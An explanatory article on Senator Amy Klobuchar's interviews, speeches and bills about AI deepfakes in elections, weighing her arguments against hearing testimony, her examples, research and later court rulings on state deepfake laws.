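# Amy Klobuchar's interviews and speeches on AI, deepfakes and democracy

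## Klobuchar's role and where she has spoken

Amy Klobuchar is a Democratic US senator from Minnesota and the state's governor-elect. Since 2023 she has argued that AI-made fakes of political candidates threaten elections and that Congress should write rules for them. She has made the case on the radio, to reporters, in committee hearings and on the Senate floor. She has also sponsored two bills that would create such rules, but Congress has passed neither.

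Klobuchar must give up her Senate seat before 4 January 2027, when she will be sworn in as governor of Minnesota. She won the election on 3 November 2026 against Lisa Demuth, the Republican speaker of the state House, and will succeed Tim Walz. According to CBS News (2026), she will be the first woman to hold the office. The date of her resignation was still open on election night, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). Walz can appoint a temporary senator if she leaves early, or leave the choice to her if she waits until just before the inauguration. Minnesotans will vote in November 2027 on who serves the rest of her term, which runs to January 2031.

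Klobuchar is the senior Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, but her work on election fakes grew out of chairing the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee) in 2023 and 2024. The Rules Committee oversees federal elections. Bills about what campaigns may show voters normally amend federal election law, so they go to this committee, and its chair largely decides when it holds hearings and votes. Klobuchar held a hearing on AI and elections on 27 September 2023 and put three of her own bills to a committee vote on 15 May 2024.

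Two days before that vote, she gave an interview to the news site Axios. Gold, in *Sen. Amy Klobuchar wants to ban deceptive AI in elections*, quotes her on the committee being the only one that included both Senate party leaders, Democrat Chuck Schumer and Republican Mitch McConnell. "What could go wrong?" she joked. Gold also recalls that, starting before the 2020 election, Klobuchar and the late Republican senator John McCain tried to pass the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for political ads on television, radio and in print to online ads. Technology companies fought it and set up their own advertising databases instead. Klobuchar thought AI would go differently because many of the companies had been asking for regulation from the start.

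### Deepfakes and the two election bills

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In a 2023 interview with WCCO Radio in Minnesota, quoted by Oakes and Freie, Klobuchar more plainly described content where "it's pretending it's the person when it's not the person". Plenty of AI use in campaign ads falls outside that description, such as drawing a skyline or tidying up a photograph. There are therefore two bills, one for deepfakes and one for AI-made ads in general.

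Klobuchar introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2023 with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrat Chris Coons. The bill would ban knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-made audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Such media count as deceptive if they appear authentic and would either give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the unaltered original would have, or make that person believe someone said or did something they didn't.

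The first of those tests suits a doctored recording, such as a real debate clip with one answer replaced by a cloned voice. The second covers a fake with no original, such as a phone call that never took place. Under both tests, the reasonable person has to consider the quality of the fake and the channel where it appears, so the same clip might be acceptable on a comedy account but not in a campaign email. Neither the 2023 text nor the later amendment defines "materially". The definition covers only "deceptive" media, so a court would have to decide whether "materially" adds anything.

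Satire and parody are exempt. Broadcasters are exempt if their news coverage makes clear that the material's authenticity is in question, and newspapers and online publications are exempt if they state that the material does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did.

Senator Amy Klobuchar's office describes the ban as covering false depictions of candidates "in political ads". The operative sentence is broader. It applies to any "person, political committee, or other entity", whether or not anyone paid to run the material. A private citizen who knowingly posts a convincing fake of a candidate to influence an election could fall under it.

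Candidates would enforce the bill. A candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution, with priority over other cases, and could sue for damages and legal costs. The candidate would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test used in most civil suits. The bill gives voters and candidates for state office no right to sue, and it contains no criminal penalties.

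Klobuchar revised the text for the committee vote in May 2024. The U.S. Senate's amended *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* has the same reasonable-person test, word for word, and a longer description of the technology it covers. The main change is the removal of a clause in the 2023 version that would have made every violation defamation per se, a category in which the law generally presumes harm to the victim's reputation.

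Klobuchar introduced the labelling bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, in March 2024 with the Republican Lisa Murkowski as co-sponsor. It would require an AI disclaimer on any political ad whose images, audio or video are substantially AI-generated. Minor edits such as cropping, resizing and colour correction would not trigger the requirement. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign law, would have to deal with violations quickly. Because the requirement depends on how an ad was made, even an AI-generated skyline that misleads nobody could still need a disclaimer.

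The Rules Committee approved both bills on 15 May 2024, along with a third, written with Collins, that would have a federal agency draw up voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. Accounts of the vote differ. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group that favoured the bills, reported a "bipartisan vote of 9–2" on the ban and the labelling bill and a unanimous one on the guidelines. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reports that only the guidelines won any support from the panel's Republicans. If Truthdig is right, all nine yes votes came from the Democratic side, and the two stronger bills had sponsors from both parties but no Republican votes in committee.

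Neither bill went further. On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar tried to pass the ban by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban on 31 March 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1213* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists only one action since, its referral to the Rules Committee the same day. As of June 2026 it had four cosponsors, the original three plus the Democrat Michael Bennet. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the day before Klobuchar becomes governor. If both chambers have not passed the bill by then, it will lapse again and another senator will have to take it up.

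### Her appearances on AI, 2023 to 2026

Klobuchar's statements in the Senate are the easiest to check. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of our Elections* is the full official transcript of the September 2023 hearing, and her office separately published her opening remarks as *Klobuchar Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing on AI*. Her two 2024 floor speeches are in the Congressional Record, the July speech under the heading *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* and the September speech in the issue for September 24.

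Senator Amy Klobuchar's office released rough transcripts of her part in two May 2025 hearings, one before the Senate Commerce Committee and the other before a Judiciary subcommittee. She returned late in the Commerce hearing to ask one more question, about deepfakes, which appears in a machine-made transcript on Dailymotion. That transcript opens with banter about the white smoke that had just announced a new pope, which dates the hearing to 8 May.

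Most of Senator Amy Klobuchar's interviews survive only as quotations chosen by reporters. These include the Axios interview and the WCCO interview, which her office's press index, *Amy in the News*, lists under 14 September 2023. They also include her Associated Press interview, which *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on 5 October. That day, she and Representative Yvette Clarke had written to the heads of Meta and X to ask what rules they planned for AI-made political ads. Clarke already had a disclaimer bill in the House and Klobuchar was sponsoring its Senate companion, so the labelling idea predates the March 2024 bill.

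Summaries can also misquote Klobuchar slightly, so a transcript is preferable where one exists. In the Axios interview, she called election fakes a "hair on fire" issue. She used the phrase again two days later at the committee vote, but Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills* (2024), a law firm's summary, prints it as a "hair-in-the-fire" moment.

One interview is available in full, as a lightly edited transcript in Laslo's *After State of Union, Klobuchar praises FEC deepfake clampdown*. The conversation took place in a Capitol corridor after President Biden's address of 7 March 2024. It covers a handful of questions, and Klobuchar answered the last one after saying she had to go.

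Her main conference appearance was at the POLITICO AI and Tech Summit in September 2024, where journalist Steven Overly interviewed her on stage. POLITICO released the interview as a podcast episode, *The election's coming up — but deepfake AI legislation isn't*, with a short written summary. The available television coverage features the bill more than Klobuchar herself. When CNN anchor Jake Tapper opened a segment with a deepfake of himself, TheWrap's *Jake Tapper Uses Deepfake of Himself to Sound Alarm* named Klobuchar, Hawley and Collins as the sponsors of a ban.

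The local press covered her throughout. In August 2024, The Minnesota Star Tribune quoted her in an editorial calling for federal action on election fakes. A year later, a deepfake of Klobuchar circulated on social media. She discussed it in an onstage interview at the Minnesota State Fair, which WCCO Radio wrote up in *Sen. Amy Klobuchar, one of Washington's harshest AI critics*, and responded to it in her essay *What I didn’t say about Sydney Sweeney*. The main item from 2026, KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill*, is a news report that does not quote her.

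Two more measures come up in the table below. Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the Republican Ted Cruz, and Congress passed it in spring 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would give everyone rights over AI-made copies of their voice and likeness.

| Date | Venue and format | Main point | What survives |
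|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | WCCO Radio, interview | A label may do for some AI material, but deepfakes of candidates are "really dangerous to a democracy" | Quotations (Oakes and Freie) |
| 27 September 2023 | Rules Committee hearing, as chair | The law has to keep up with AI's risk to elections, and Congress "cannot afford to wait" | Full transcript (U.S. Senate) |
| 5 October 2023 | Associated Press, interview | Disclaimers on AI-made election ads are "the bare minimum" | Quotations (O'Brien) |
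| 7 March 2024 | Ask a Pol, corridor interview | Rules should have "two levels": ban deepfakes, label the next grade down | Full transcript, lightly edited (Laslo) |
| 13 May 2024 | Axios, interview | Congress should pass her bills before the November election | Quotations (Gold) |
| 15 May 2024 | Rules Committee vote, as chair | AI fakes can deceive voters, and neither party should want them | Quotations (Mintz, Truthdig) |
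| 31 July 2024 | Senate floor, unanimous consent request | States have already acted, and the Senate should pass the ban | Full text (Congressional Record) |
| August 2024 | Newspaper editorial | Washington needs to act as well as the states | Quotation (The Minnesota Star Tribune) |
| September 2024 | POLITICO AI and Tech Summit, on-stage interview | The dangers of AI in an election then weeks away, with her bills still not law | Podcast audio and a summary (POLITICO) |
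| 24 September 2024 | Senate floor, speech | AI makes it easier for foreign powers to spread deceptive content in US elections | Full text (Congressional Record) |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee hearing, questions | After the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress should protect voice and likeness too | Rough transcript of her part (Senator Amy Klobuchar's office) |
| May 2025 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, remarks and questions | The NO FAKES Act "protects everybody", not only artists | Rough transcript of her part (Senator Amy Klobuchar's office) |
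| August 2025 | WCCO Radio at the Minnesota State Fair, on-stage interview | AI can do a great deal of good but needs controls | Quotations (WCCO Radio) |
| August 2025 | Newspaper essay | People should be able to make platforms take down deepfakes of them | Her own text (Klobuchar) |
| 19 September 2026 | Radio station's news report | She is negotiating a bill with Republicans on catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Summary only (KFGO) |

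## The argument that voters must be able to tell a real candidate from a fake

Klobuchar's main argument about AI is that elections only work if voters know whether the person they see or hear is really the candidate. She usually describes two candidates, one the listener supports and one the listener doesn't, to show that either party could be the victim. On WCCO Radio in September 2023, her examples were a fake Donald Trump and a fake Elizabeth Warren, as Oakes and Freie reported. Two weeks later she told the Rules Committee that it was "untenable in a democracy" for people not to know who was talking, according to the opening statement her office released. In its report on the hearing, the Minneapolis television station KARE 11 quoted her as saying more bluntly that the confusion "literally could undermine our entire democracy".

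At the committee vote in May 2024, Klobuchar objected to ads that leave people unsure whether they are watching "the candidate you love or the candidate you dislike", as Truthdig reported. She made the point most strongly in her Senate speech of 24 September 2024, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, where she said "We cannot have a functioning democracy" if people can't tell whether it is really their candidate. She was talking about how well elections work, so a paraphrase that drops "functioning" overstates her claim. Chuck Schumer, not Klobuchar, said at the May 2024 meeting that democracy "may never recover", although Truthdig's page prints that line in large type just above a quotation from her.

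Her argument has four premises:

1. Voters choose partly by what candidates say and do.
2. Many viewers cannot spot a good fake, especially if they see only a few seconds of it.
3. Enough voters will come across such fakes for it to matter.
4. Corrections will come too late, or will fail to undo the first impression.

The first three premises are enough to show that fakes will deceive some voters. The stronger conclusion, that elections stop working as a way for people to choose their leaders, also requires that the deception survive correction and be common enough to change results or make voters doubt genuine recordings. Klobuchar moves between the two conclusions, often within one speech.

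Few people dispute that voters rely on what candidates say. Klobuchar told The Minnesota Star Tribune in 2024 that democracy depends on the information voters use to decide. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Jeff Merkley said that when friends no longer knew what to believe in politics, he had advised them to listen to the candidates themselves. That advice fails if what they hear is a convincing deepfake. Even the hearing's firmest opponent of new rules said it was up to voters to judge what is true and false in politics, which they can only do if they know who said what.

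### The hearing of 27 September 2023

Steve Simon, who runs Minnesota's elections as secretary of state, was one of five witnesses. He thought AI could powerfully amplify old threats to democracy but was not a threat "in and of itself". He remembered a paper leaflet from some 20 years earlier that told people in one neighbourhood to vote on Tuesday if their surnames began with A to L and on Wednesday otherwise. AI could produce the same lie as a polished email or a deepfake. Simon also warned of the "liar's dividend", which means that once people know fakes exist, they can dismiss a genuine video they don't like as fake. He was still fairly hopeful because Americans had adapted to the internet and social media.

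Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, said that deceptive AI, if unchecked, could make it "virtually impossible" to know who was truly speaking in a political message. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, was most worried about false information on where and how to vote, which she said had disproportionately targeted communities of colour.

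The two witnesses Fischer introduced for the Republicans were sceptical. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University, saw no reason to think AI would change the ratio of truth to deception. He thought crude edits and Photoshop already worked well enough, and that the hard part of a misinformation campaign was getting people to see the material. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said deepfakes had played little if any role in the 2020 presidential election and that nothing indicated they were changing how people voted. He said fakes in the current campaign had been promptly exposed and even ridiculed. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said he completely disagreed with the panel on a number of topics and wished its members could see his classified briefings. Those briefings may give Warner good reason for alarm, but the public can't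 check them.

Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, published a lightly edited text of the hearing that attributes several of Chilson's answers to Simon, so Simon seems to argue against the kind of bill he had just praised. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-130*, identifies the speakers correctly.

Klobuchar later emphasized the witnesses' agreement. Before the main questioning, she had asked all five whether AI posed a risk of deceiving voters and undermining elections. "There is at least a risk?" she added, and they nodded. They nodded again when she asked whether there should be guardrails, her usual word for legal limits on AI, to protect voters "from this threat". In her closing remarks, she said every witness had acknowledged "a risk to our democracy". Ten months later, according to the Congressional Record, she told the Senate that AI had the potential to upend the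 election and that the witnesses from both parties had all "agreed that this was a threat".

She had some basis for the word, since it was in her second question and nobody objected. But Cohn had testified minutes earlier that there was "simply no evidence that AI poses a unique threat" to political discussion. His nod fits the weaker conclusion that some voters might be fooled, but it doesn't support a claim about upending elections.

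### Her examples

The Warren video was a fake television interview in which the senator seemed to say that Republicans should not be allowed to vote. Klobuchar told the hearing that nearly 200,000 Twitter users saw it in a week, a small audience for a presidential campaign. She also called it an ad, when it was a clip on social media, but she was right in substance that Warren never said it.

The Trump example was a video attack ad from Florida governor Ron DeSantis, then running against Trump for the Republican nomination. It included fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser during the Covid pandemic. Truthdig dates the video to June 2023, but Klobuchar told the Senate in July 2024 that it came out "in the New Hampshire primary", which took place in January 2024. DeSantis was already campaigning in June 2023, so she may have meant the primary season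 in general, or confused the video with the robocall. Roll Call (2023) described both the Warren and the Trump fakes as "widely debunked", which supports Cohn more than Klobuchar.

Klobuchar's best example is a robocall, but she got it wrong in September 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. "Your vote makes a difference this November, not this Tuesday," the voice said in a recording CBS News obtained. A Democratic operative working for a rival candidate admitted commissioning the calls. Truthdig describes the voice as AI-generated, and a speaker at another U.S. Senate hearing, on election deepfakes, called the robocall a "chilling example" of AI interference. Klobuchar had treated it the same way. She and Susan Collins cited it in a letter about AI-generated disinformation that asked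 the federal Election Assistance Commission for better guidance to election officials, according to Collins's office. The Royal Examiner reports that Klobuchar, as committee chair, also cited the call when arguing that AI was already interfering with elections.

Yet on 24 September 2024 she told the Senate that the call "wasn't actually created by AI" and that the voice belonged to a magician impersonating Biden. She may have confused the person who made the recording with the voice on it. The error matters because her bill's deepfake ban covers only AI-made media, so it would not have applied to a call by a human mimic. Chilson could also have cited such a call as proof that deceivers don't need AI.

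The corrected facts make the call stronger evidence than Klobuchar's account did. It imitated a candidate, went straight to voters and left little time for a correction. It also tried to keep people from voting, and Cohn himself had told the committee that the government's interest is "at its most compelling" when false speech misleads people about the voting process. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, so the call didn't change the result, though it may have kept some people at home.

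Her other examples do not involve fake candidates. In the same September speech, she mentioned that AI had made Taylor Swift appear to endorse a candidate she had not endorsed. That could mislead a fan, but knowing a real candidate from a fake one would not help, because the person being faked was Swift. In 2023 Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and getting an address, 1234 Elm Street, that does not exist there. This was a chatbot error that involved no impersonation and probably no intent to deceive.

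Klobuchar's broadest example is foreign interference. She cited a public intelligence report from that month on efforts by Iran, China and Russia, and a Justice Department operation against Russian-backed activity that included AI-made disinformation. She also cited the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, who had testified that AI makes deceptive content easier to amplify. This evidence supports Simon's view of AI as an amplifier, but it has much less to do with fake candidates, because a foreign government can spread false stories without imitating anyone. In July 2024 she also brought up an investigation that found Chinese meddling in Canadian elections, but she did not say AI was involved.

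### How well viewers spot fakes

A July 2024 parody video that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris led Klobuchar to argue that people who see only part of a fake may believe it. She said in September that people who watched the whole video might realise it was fake, but many see only snippets, and some had talked to her as if it were real. She had already made the point when arguing for her labelling bill, saying in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024) that some viewers "only watch a few sentences" and take the voice for Harris's own.

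The research cited at the 2023 hearing partly supports Klobuchar. Merkley mentioned a 2020 study in which 85 percent of those who saw deepfakes found them credible. Wiley cited a study by the research organisation RAND, in which between a third and a half of more than 2,500 participants took a deepfake to be accurate. Cohn answered with a 2021 study that found political deepfakes no more credible or emotionally manipulative than fakes made without AI. That study used a deepfake of Warren made well before the clip Klobuchar complained about.

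These findings are compatible, because deepfakes can fool half their audience and still be no more deceptive than an old-fashioned doctored video. Klobuchar's premise depends only on the first finding, that many people fall for them. Cohn's comparison is relevant to whether AI deserves its own law. His example of deception without AI was a 2012 ad in which Mitt Romney's campaign cut lines from a Barack Obama speech, so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners' hard work. Potter replied that Obama had at least spoken the words, whereas a deepfake invents them. That difference is important for a rule about impersonation, but a viewer misled about Obama is no better off because the words were real.

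Nobody at the hearing said how long the participants in these studies had watched, so the figures are not a direct test of her claim about a few seconds. The figures are also old, and the share of people fooled is probably higher now because the tools for cloning voices and faces have improved a great deal since 2021.

Cohn's study also found that digital literacy and political knowledge both made people better at spotting deepfakes. Cohn took this as a reason to educate voters instead of restricting speech. But the result also helps Klobuchar's argument, because it means that fakes work best on people who follow politics least. She had those people in mind when she told the Senate that confusion over the Harris video might "seem strange" to Washington insiders.

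### How many fakes reach voters

In 2023 Klobuchar could point to a handful of cases. In April 2026 The American Prospect (2026) described American politics as inundated with AI deepfakes. In June Peggy Flanagan, a Democratic candidate for Minnesota's other Senate seat, criticised an attack ad from North Star Dawn PAC that used a manipulated photo of her (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*). In October Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate, sent her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a cease-and-desist demand over deepfake ads that she said "undermine our democratic process" (Walker, 2026, *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*).

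These cases weaken Chilson's point about distribution. Getting people to see a fake is hard for an anonymous prankster, but much easier for a sitting congressman or a political action committee, which can pay to show voters an ad. By 2026, established political players were making deepfakes, although in 2023 it was reasonable to expect that most would come from the fringes.

Some AI-made ads, though, are unlikely to fool anyone. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) opens with a California ad in which Governor Gavin Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks the next governor. The ad shows real people saying invented words, but no sensible viewer would think it was filmed. A count of AI ads that includes this one overstates how often voters see a fake they might believe. A candidate's complaint also doesn't show how many people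 were fooled.

### Whether corrections work

Cohn told the committee that in more than a decade as a First Amendment lawyer he had rarely seen a falsehood that the truth could not counter. Potter asked the senators to imagine a secretly recorded video of a candidate making racist remarks, followed by the candidate's denial. He thought most people would believe what they saw in the video. Wiley added that repeated exposure had deepened belief in the fake in the RAND study, which would be a problem for corrections that show the clip again. Klobuchar pointed out that television networks take down highly deceptive ads when they find them, while online platforms had no such rules. She went further in a 2025 newspaper essay, writing that fakes do lasting harm even to viewers who recognise them.

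Her own examples are mixed evidence that corrections work. Journalists exposed the Warren and Trump fakes quickly, but not everyone who saw the fakes necessarily saw the corrections. The robocall left almost no time for a correction. Corrections probably work better in larger races, since a fake of a president attracts reporters from across the country, while a fake of a county commissioner may attract none. In February 2024, Josh Lawson, who directed work on AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute, told Michigan Public (2024) that he worried about fakes in lower-profile elections, given the collapse of local news. He also worried about AI voices that could phone voters individually and give them false information about their polling place.

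Such a dispute has since arisen in a state race, over an ad that faked Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp (CBS News, *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case*, 2026). Klobuchar's ban would not have helped Kipp, because it protects only candidates for federal office. Those candidates are also the most likely to have reporters checking what they supposedly said.

### Whether elections stop working

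The evidence from recent national elections goes against the strong conclusion. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares the predictions of AI-driven manipulation with what happened. It concludes that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence on national elections. Among its reasons are that persuading large numbers of people is difficult with any tool, and that a fake has to compete for attention with everything else people read and watch. Both reasons apply to Klobuchar's argument, because a voter can believe a fake and still vote the same way, and most fakes never reach most voters.

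In a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the author accepts that tricking people into not voting, or into voting on false information, is "injurious to our democratic system". But he finds that deepfakes "have not significantly harmed our elections", and recalls hearing since 2018 that they would overwhelm the next election. Repeated false alarms are a reason to doubt the next warning, but a weak one while the technology is changing this fast. Deepfakes were much harder to make and easier to spot in 2018 than in the 2026 midterms.

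Klobuchar's strong conclusion could still come true in two ways. One is that a late fake decides a very close race by moving a few hundred votes, which an overall finding about national elections can't rule out. The other is Simon's liar's dividend, which doesn't require any fake to succeed. If enough voters stop trusting recordings, a candidate caught on tape can deny it, and people lose a way of holding politicians to what they said. This is closer to the breakdown she describes than a handful of deceived voters would be, and it is harder for her to fix, because a law that removes fakes doesn't make anyone believe real recordings.

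## The case for banning some AI fakes and labelling others

Klobuchar wants stricter rules for AI-made content the more it could mislead voters. Convincing fakes of candidates would have to be removed, and the candidates could sue. Parody and other AI-made ads would be allowed with a disclaimer, and cosmetic edits would not need one. She put this most briefly in the corridor interview Laslo recorded in March 2024, where she described "two levels": a ban on deepfakes and "labeling for the next grade down of AI".

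In July 2024 she told the Senate that the ban was for "the worst of the worst", according to the Congressional Record. The other bill would require labels on ads that openly support or oppose a candidate, ask for campaign money, or mention a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the general election, according to Mintz. A missing label could cost up to $50,000 per ad.

The two bills overlap more than Klobuchar suggests. The labelling bill covers an edit only if it creates a "fundamentally different understanding", which is also part of the ban's test for deceptive media. A doctored clip of a candidate that is misleading enough to need a label may therefore be misleading enough to ban. The fakes that would be labelled but not banned are mostly parody, obvious fantasy and invented scenes with no candidate in them.

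### Three hard cases

In April 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an ad about what would happen if Biden won again, using realistic fake photos of boarded-up shops, armoured patrols and waves of immigrants. O'Brien reports that Klobuchar told the Associated Press the proposed rules would likely ban such an ad. The text of her bill doesn't support that, because the ban covers fakes of candidates, and an invented street scene doesn't show Biden saying or doing anything. The ad was also openly about the future, so it belongs with the material she would label. O'Brien paraphrases her answer, however, and Klobuchar may have been thinking of her proposals as a whole. She also expected the rules to ban the image of Trump hugging Fauci. The bill supports that better, because the image shows a candidate doing something he didn't do.

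The New Hampshire robocall fits the ban well because it used a clone of a candidate's voice to keep voters at home. A labelling rule would not have helped, since nobody running such a scheme would announce that the voice was fake. But the ban might not have stopped the call in time either, because Biden would have had to find out who was behind it and get a court order before the polls opened. The threat of damages might still deter future callers.

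The third case is the Harris parody. Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published it on YouTube on 26 July 2024 with the label "PARODY" and a notice about digitally generated sound or visuals, according to court extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Elon Musk then shared it on X, which he owns, without the label or the notice. Five days later, Klobuchar told the Senate that the video was a parody and "wouldn't fall under the deepfake ban", but that it should carry a disclaimer even under X's own rules. She said it had no disclaimer, which was true of Musk's post but not of the original.

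Her figure of 130 million views is accurate for Musk's post. *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) reported more than 123 million on 29 July, and KQED later reported 130 million, citing X. But one person can account for several views, and the count doesn't show how many people played the video or believed it.

It is doubtful that the labelling bill would have covered Musk's post, because the bill applies to political advertising and a court might not count a post on someone's own account as an ad. In that case, neither bill would cover the fake with the largest audience of any Klobuchar has cited. The ban's parody exemption is also awkward here, because it would allow a joke video even if it fooled people, and she argued that some viewers had taken the voice for Harris's own.

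### Why she wants federal rules

Klobuchar says that rules would protect AI's benefits as well as limit its harms. In July 2024 she quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had written that it was "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". She answered that elected representatives have to choose the direction. She said that without guardrails on scams, intellectual property, national security and democracy, the country would not "unleash the potential" of AI. This is an argument for regulating AI in general. People may well adopt a technology more readily if they trust it, but that gives little reason to think that a ban on fake candidates would speed up AI's use in, say, medicine.

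Her second argument is that both Republican and Democratic states had already acted. She counted 18 with laws on AI in elections, including Texas, which had unanimously banned deepfake videos of candidates, and Minnesota, where she thought one legislator had voted no. Eight required disclaimers, including Florida, where Ron DeSantis had signed the law. This is good evidence that the idea isn't partisan, but it doesn't show that the laws are sound. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, voted for her state's law in 2023 and later sued to block it.

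Klobuchar also argues that companies' own policies are not enough. By October 2023, Google had promised to label AI-made election ads, while Meta had no rule specific to them. Mintz reports that she told the Rules Committee in May 2024, "We cannot rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments." If she was right about X's rules, Musk's post supports her argument, because he ignored the rules of a platform he owned.

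Klobuchar told the Senate that OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce backed the ban, and that companies wanted to be able to point to a law that "says we have to take it down". Her bill may not give them that, because it applies to those who knowingly distribute a fake to influence an election or raise money, and a platform can usually say that it has no such purpose. The same issue arose when X challenged Minnesota's law, which also requires intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Provinzino found no evidence that X shared deepfakes with that intent, so X lacked standing, or the right to bring the claim. Under Klobuchar's bill, a candidate might still win a court order against the person who posted the fake.

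Her last argument, which she made to Axios in May 2024, was that the bills should pass immediately because "the biggest abuse of this would occur in the fall". But a November deadline left less time to settle the free-speech objections.

### The committee votes and the floor exchange

On 15 May 2024, the Rules Committee voted 11–0 for the voluntary guidelines and 9–2 for both the ban and the labelling bill. According to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*, the 9–2 counts left out senators who voted by proxy, including the Republicans Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, who were both opposed. The counts therefore understate Republican opposition. The bills were still the first major AI legislation to get through a Senate committee that year, according to Axios (2024).

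On 31 July, fewer than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the two contested bills by unanimous consent. Her exchange with Deb Fischer went as follows.

1. Klobuchar asked for the ban first. She said that it exempted parody, satire and news reporting, and that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted it to survive in court. Her list of supporters included more than 40 national security experts and former officials.
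2. Fischer said she too was concerned about deepfakes, but objected. She called the bill "overly broad" and said it would prohibit political ads that used common image and video editing programs. Its vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech, and it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic election bill.
3. Klobuchar replied that Josh Hawley, the lead Republican sponsor, would never back a radical or broad bill. She brought up the New Hampshire robocall and said the ban was "narrowly tailored".
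4. She then asked for the labelling bill. It left out cosmetic changes, she said, and the Supreme Court had "repeatedly upheld disclosure laws".
5. Fischer objected again. The bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, which in her view had failed because they burdened free speech. She said she would welcome a "thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes.
6. Klobuchar closed by calling inaction "outrageous" and hoping that the Senate would come back to the subject in the fall.

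Klobuchar only partly answered the charge that the bill was too broad. The exemptions she had listed were relevant, but Hawley's support shows only that one conservative found the bill acceptable. A better reply would have been that the ban covers deceptive fakes of candidates, so an ad edited with ordinary software would be safe unless it misled people about a candidate. Fischer's description made the ban sound much wider than it is.

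Fischer had complained in committee that the bills defined AI too loosely for speakers to know whether they risked a penalty, according to *With GOP opposed, U.S. Senate panel advances bills to combat AI*. Klobuchar didn't answer this complaint or name any term she would tighten, and she said nothing about careful speakers who might stay silent to avoid a lawsuit. After the committee vote she had offered to work through any specific concerns, and she could have addressed this one by redrafting.

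Klobuchar also did not answer Fischer's weakest complaint, which was about recycling failed bills. A bill can fail for many reasons, and John McCain had backed one of the two Fischer named, the Honest Ads Act. Klobuchar did answer the free-speech objection to the labelling bill directly, by citing the Supreme Court.

### What the courts have decided since

Since that exchange, federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

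The fullest court decision is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in which Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a state law, AB 2839. Like Klobuchar's ban, it targeted "materially deceptive" media. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law that restricts speech because of its content to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He agreed with Klobuchar that political deepfakes put elections at risk, citing the Biden robocall as one example. But he found that the law went too far because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and let anyone who received a fake sue. He also found it unconstitutionally vague.

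Klobuchar's ban avoids some of these faults. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, and only the person depicted can sue. Mendez suggested a similar limit, but he would have allowed suits only by candidates who were "actually harmed". Klobuchar's bill lets a court stop a fake without proof of harm. Mendez's other main objection, that defamation and privacy law, fact-checking and public education may deal with the problem while restricting less speech, also applies to her bill. The ban would have a better chance in court than AB 2839, but Klobuchar was too confident in calling it narrowly tailored.

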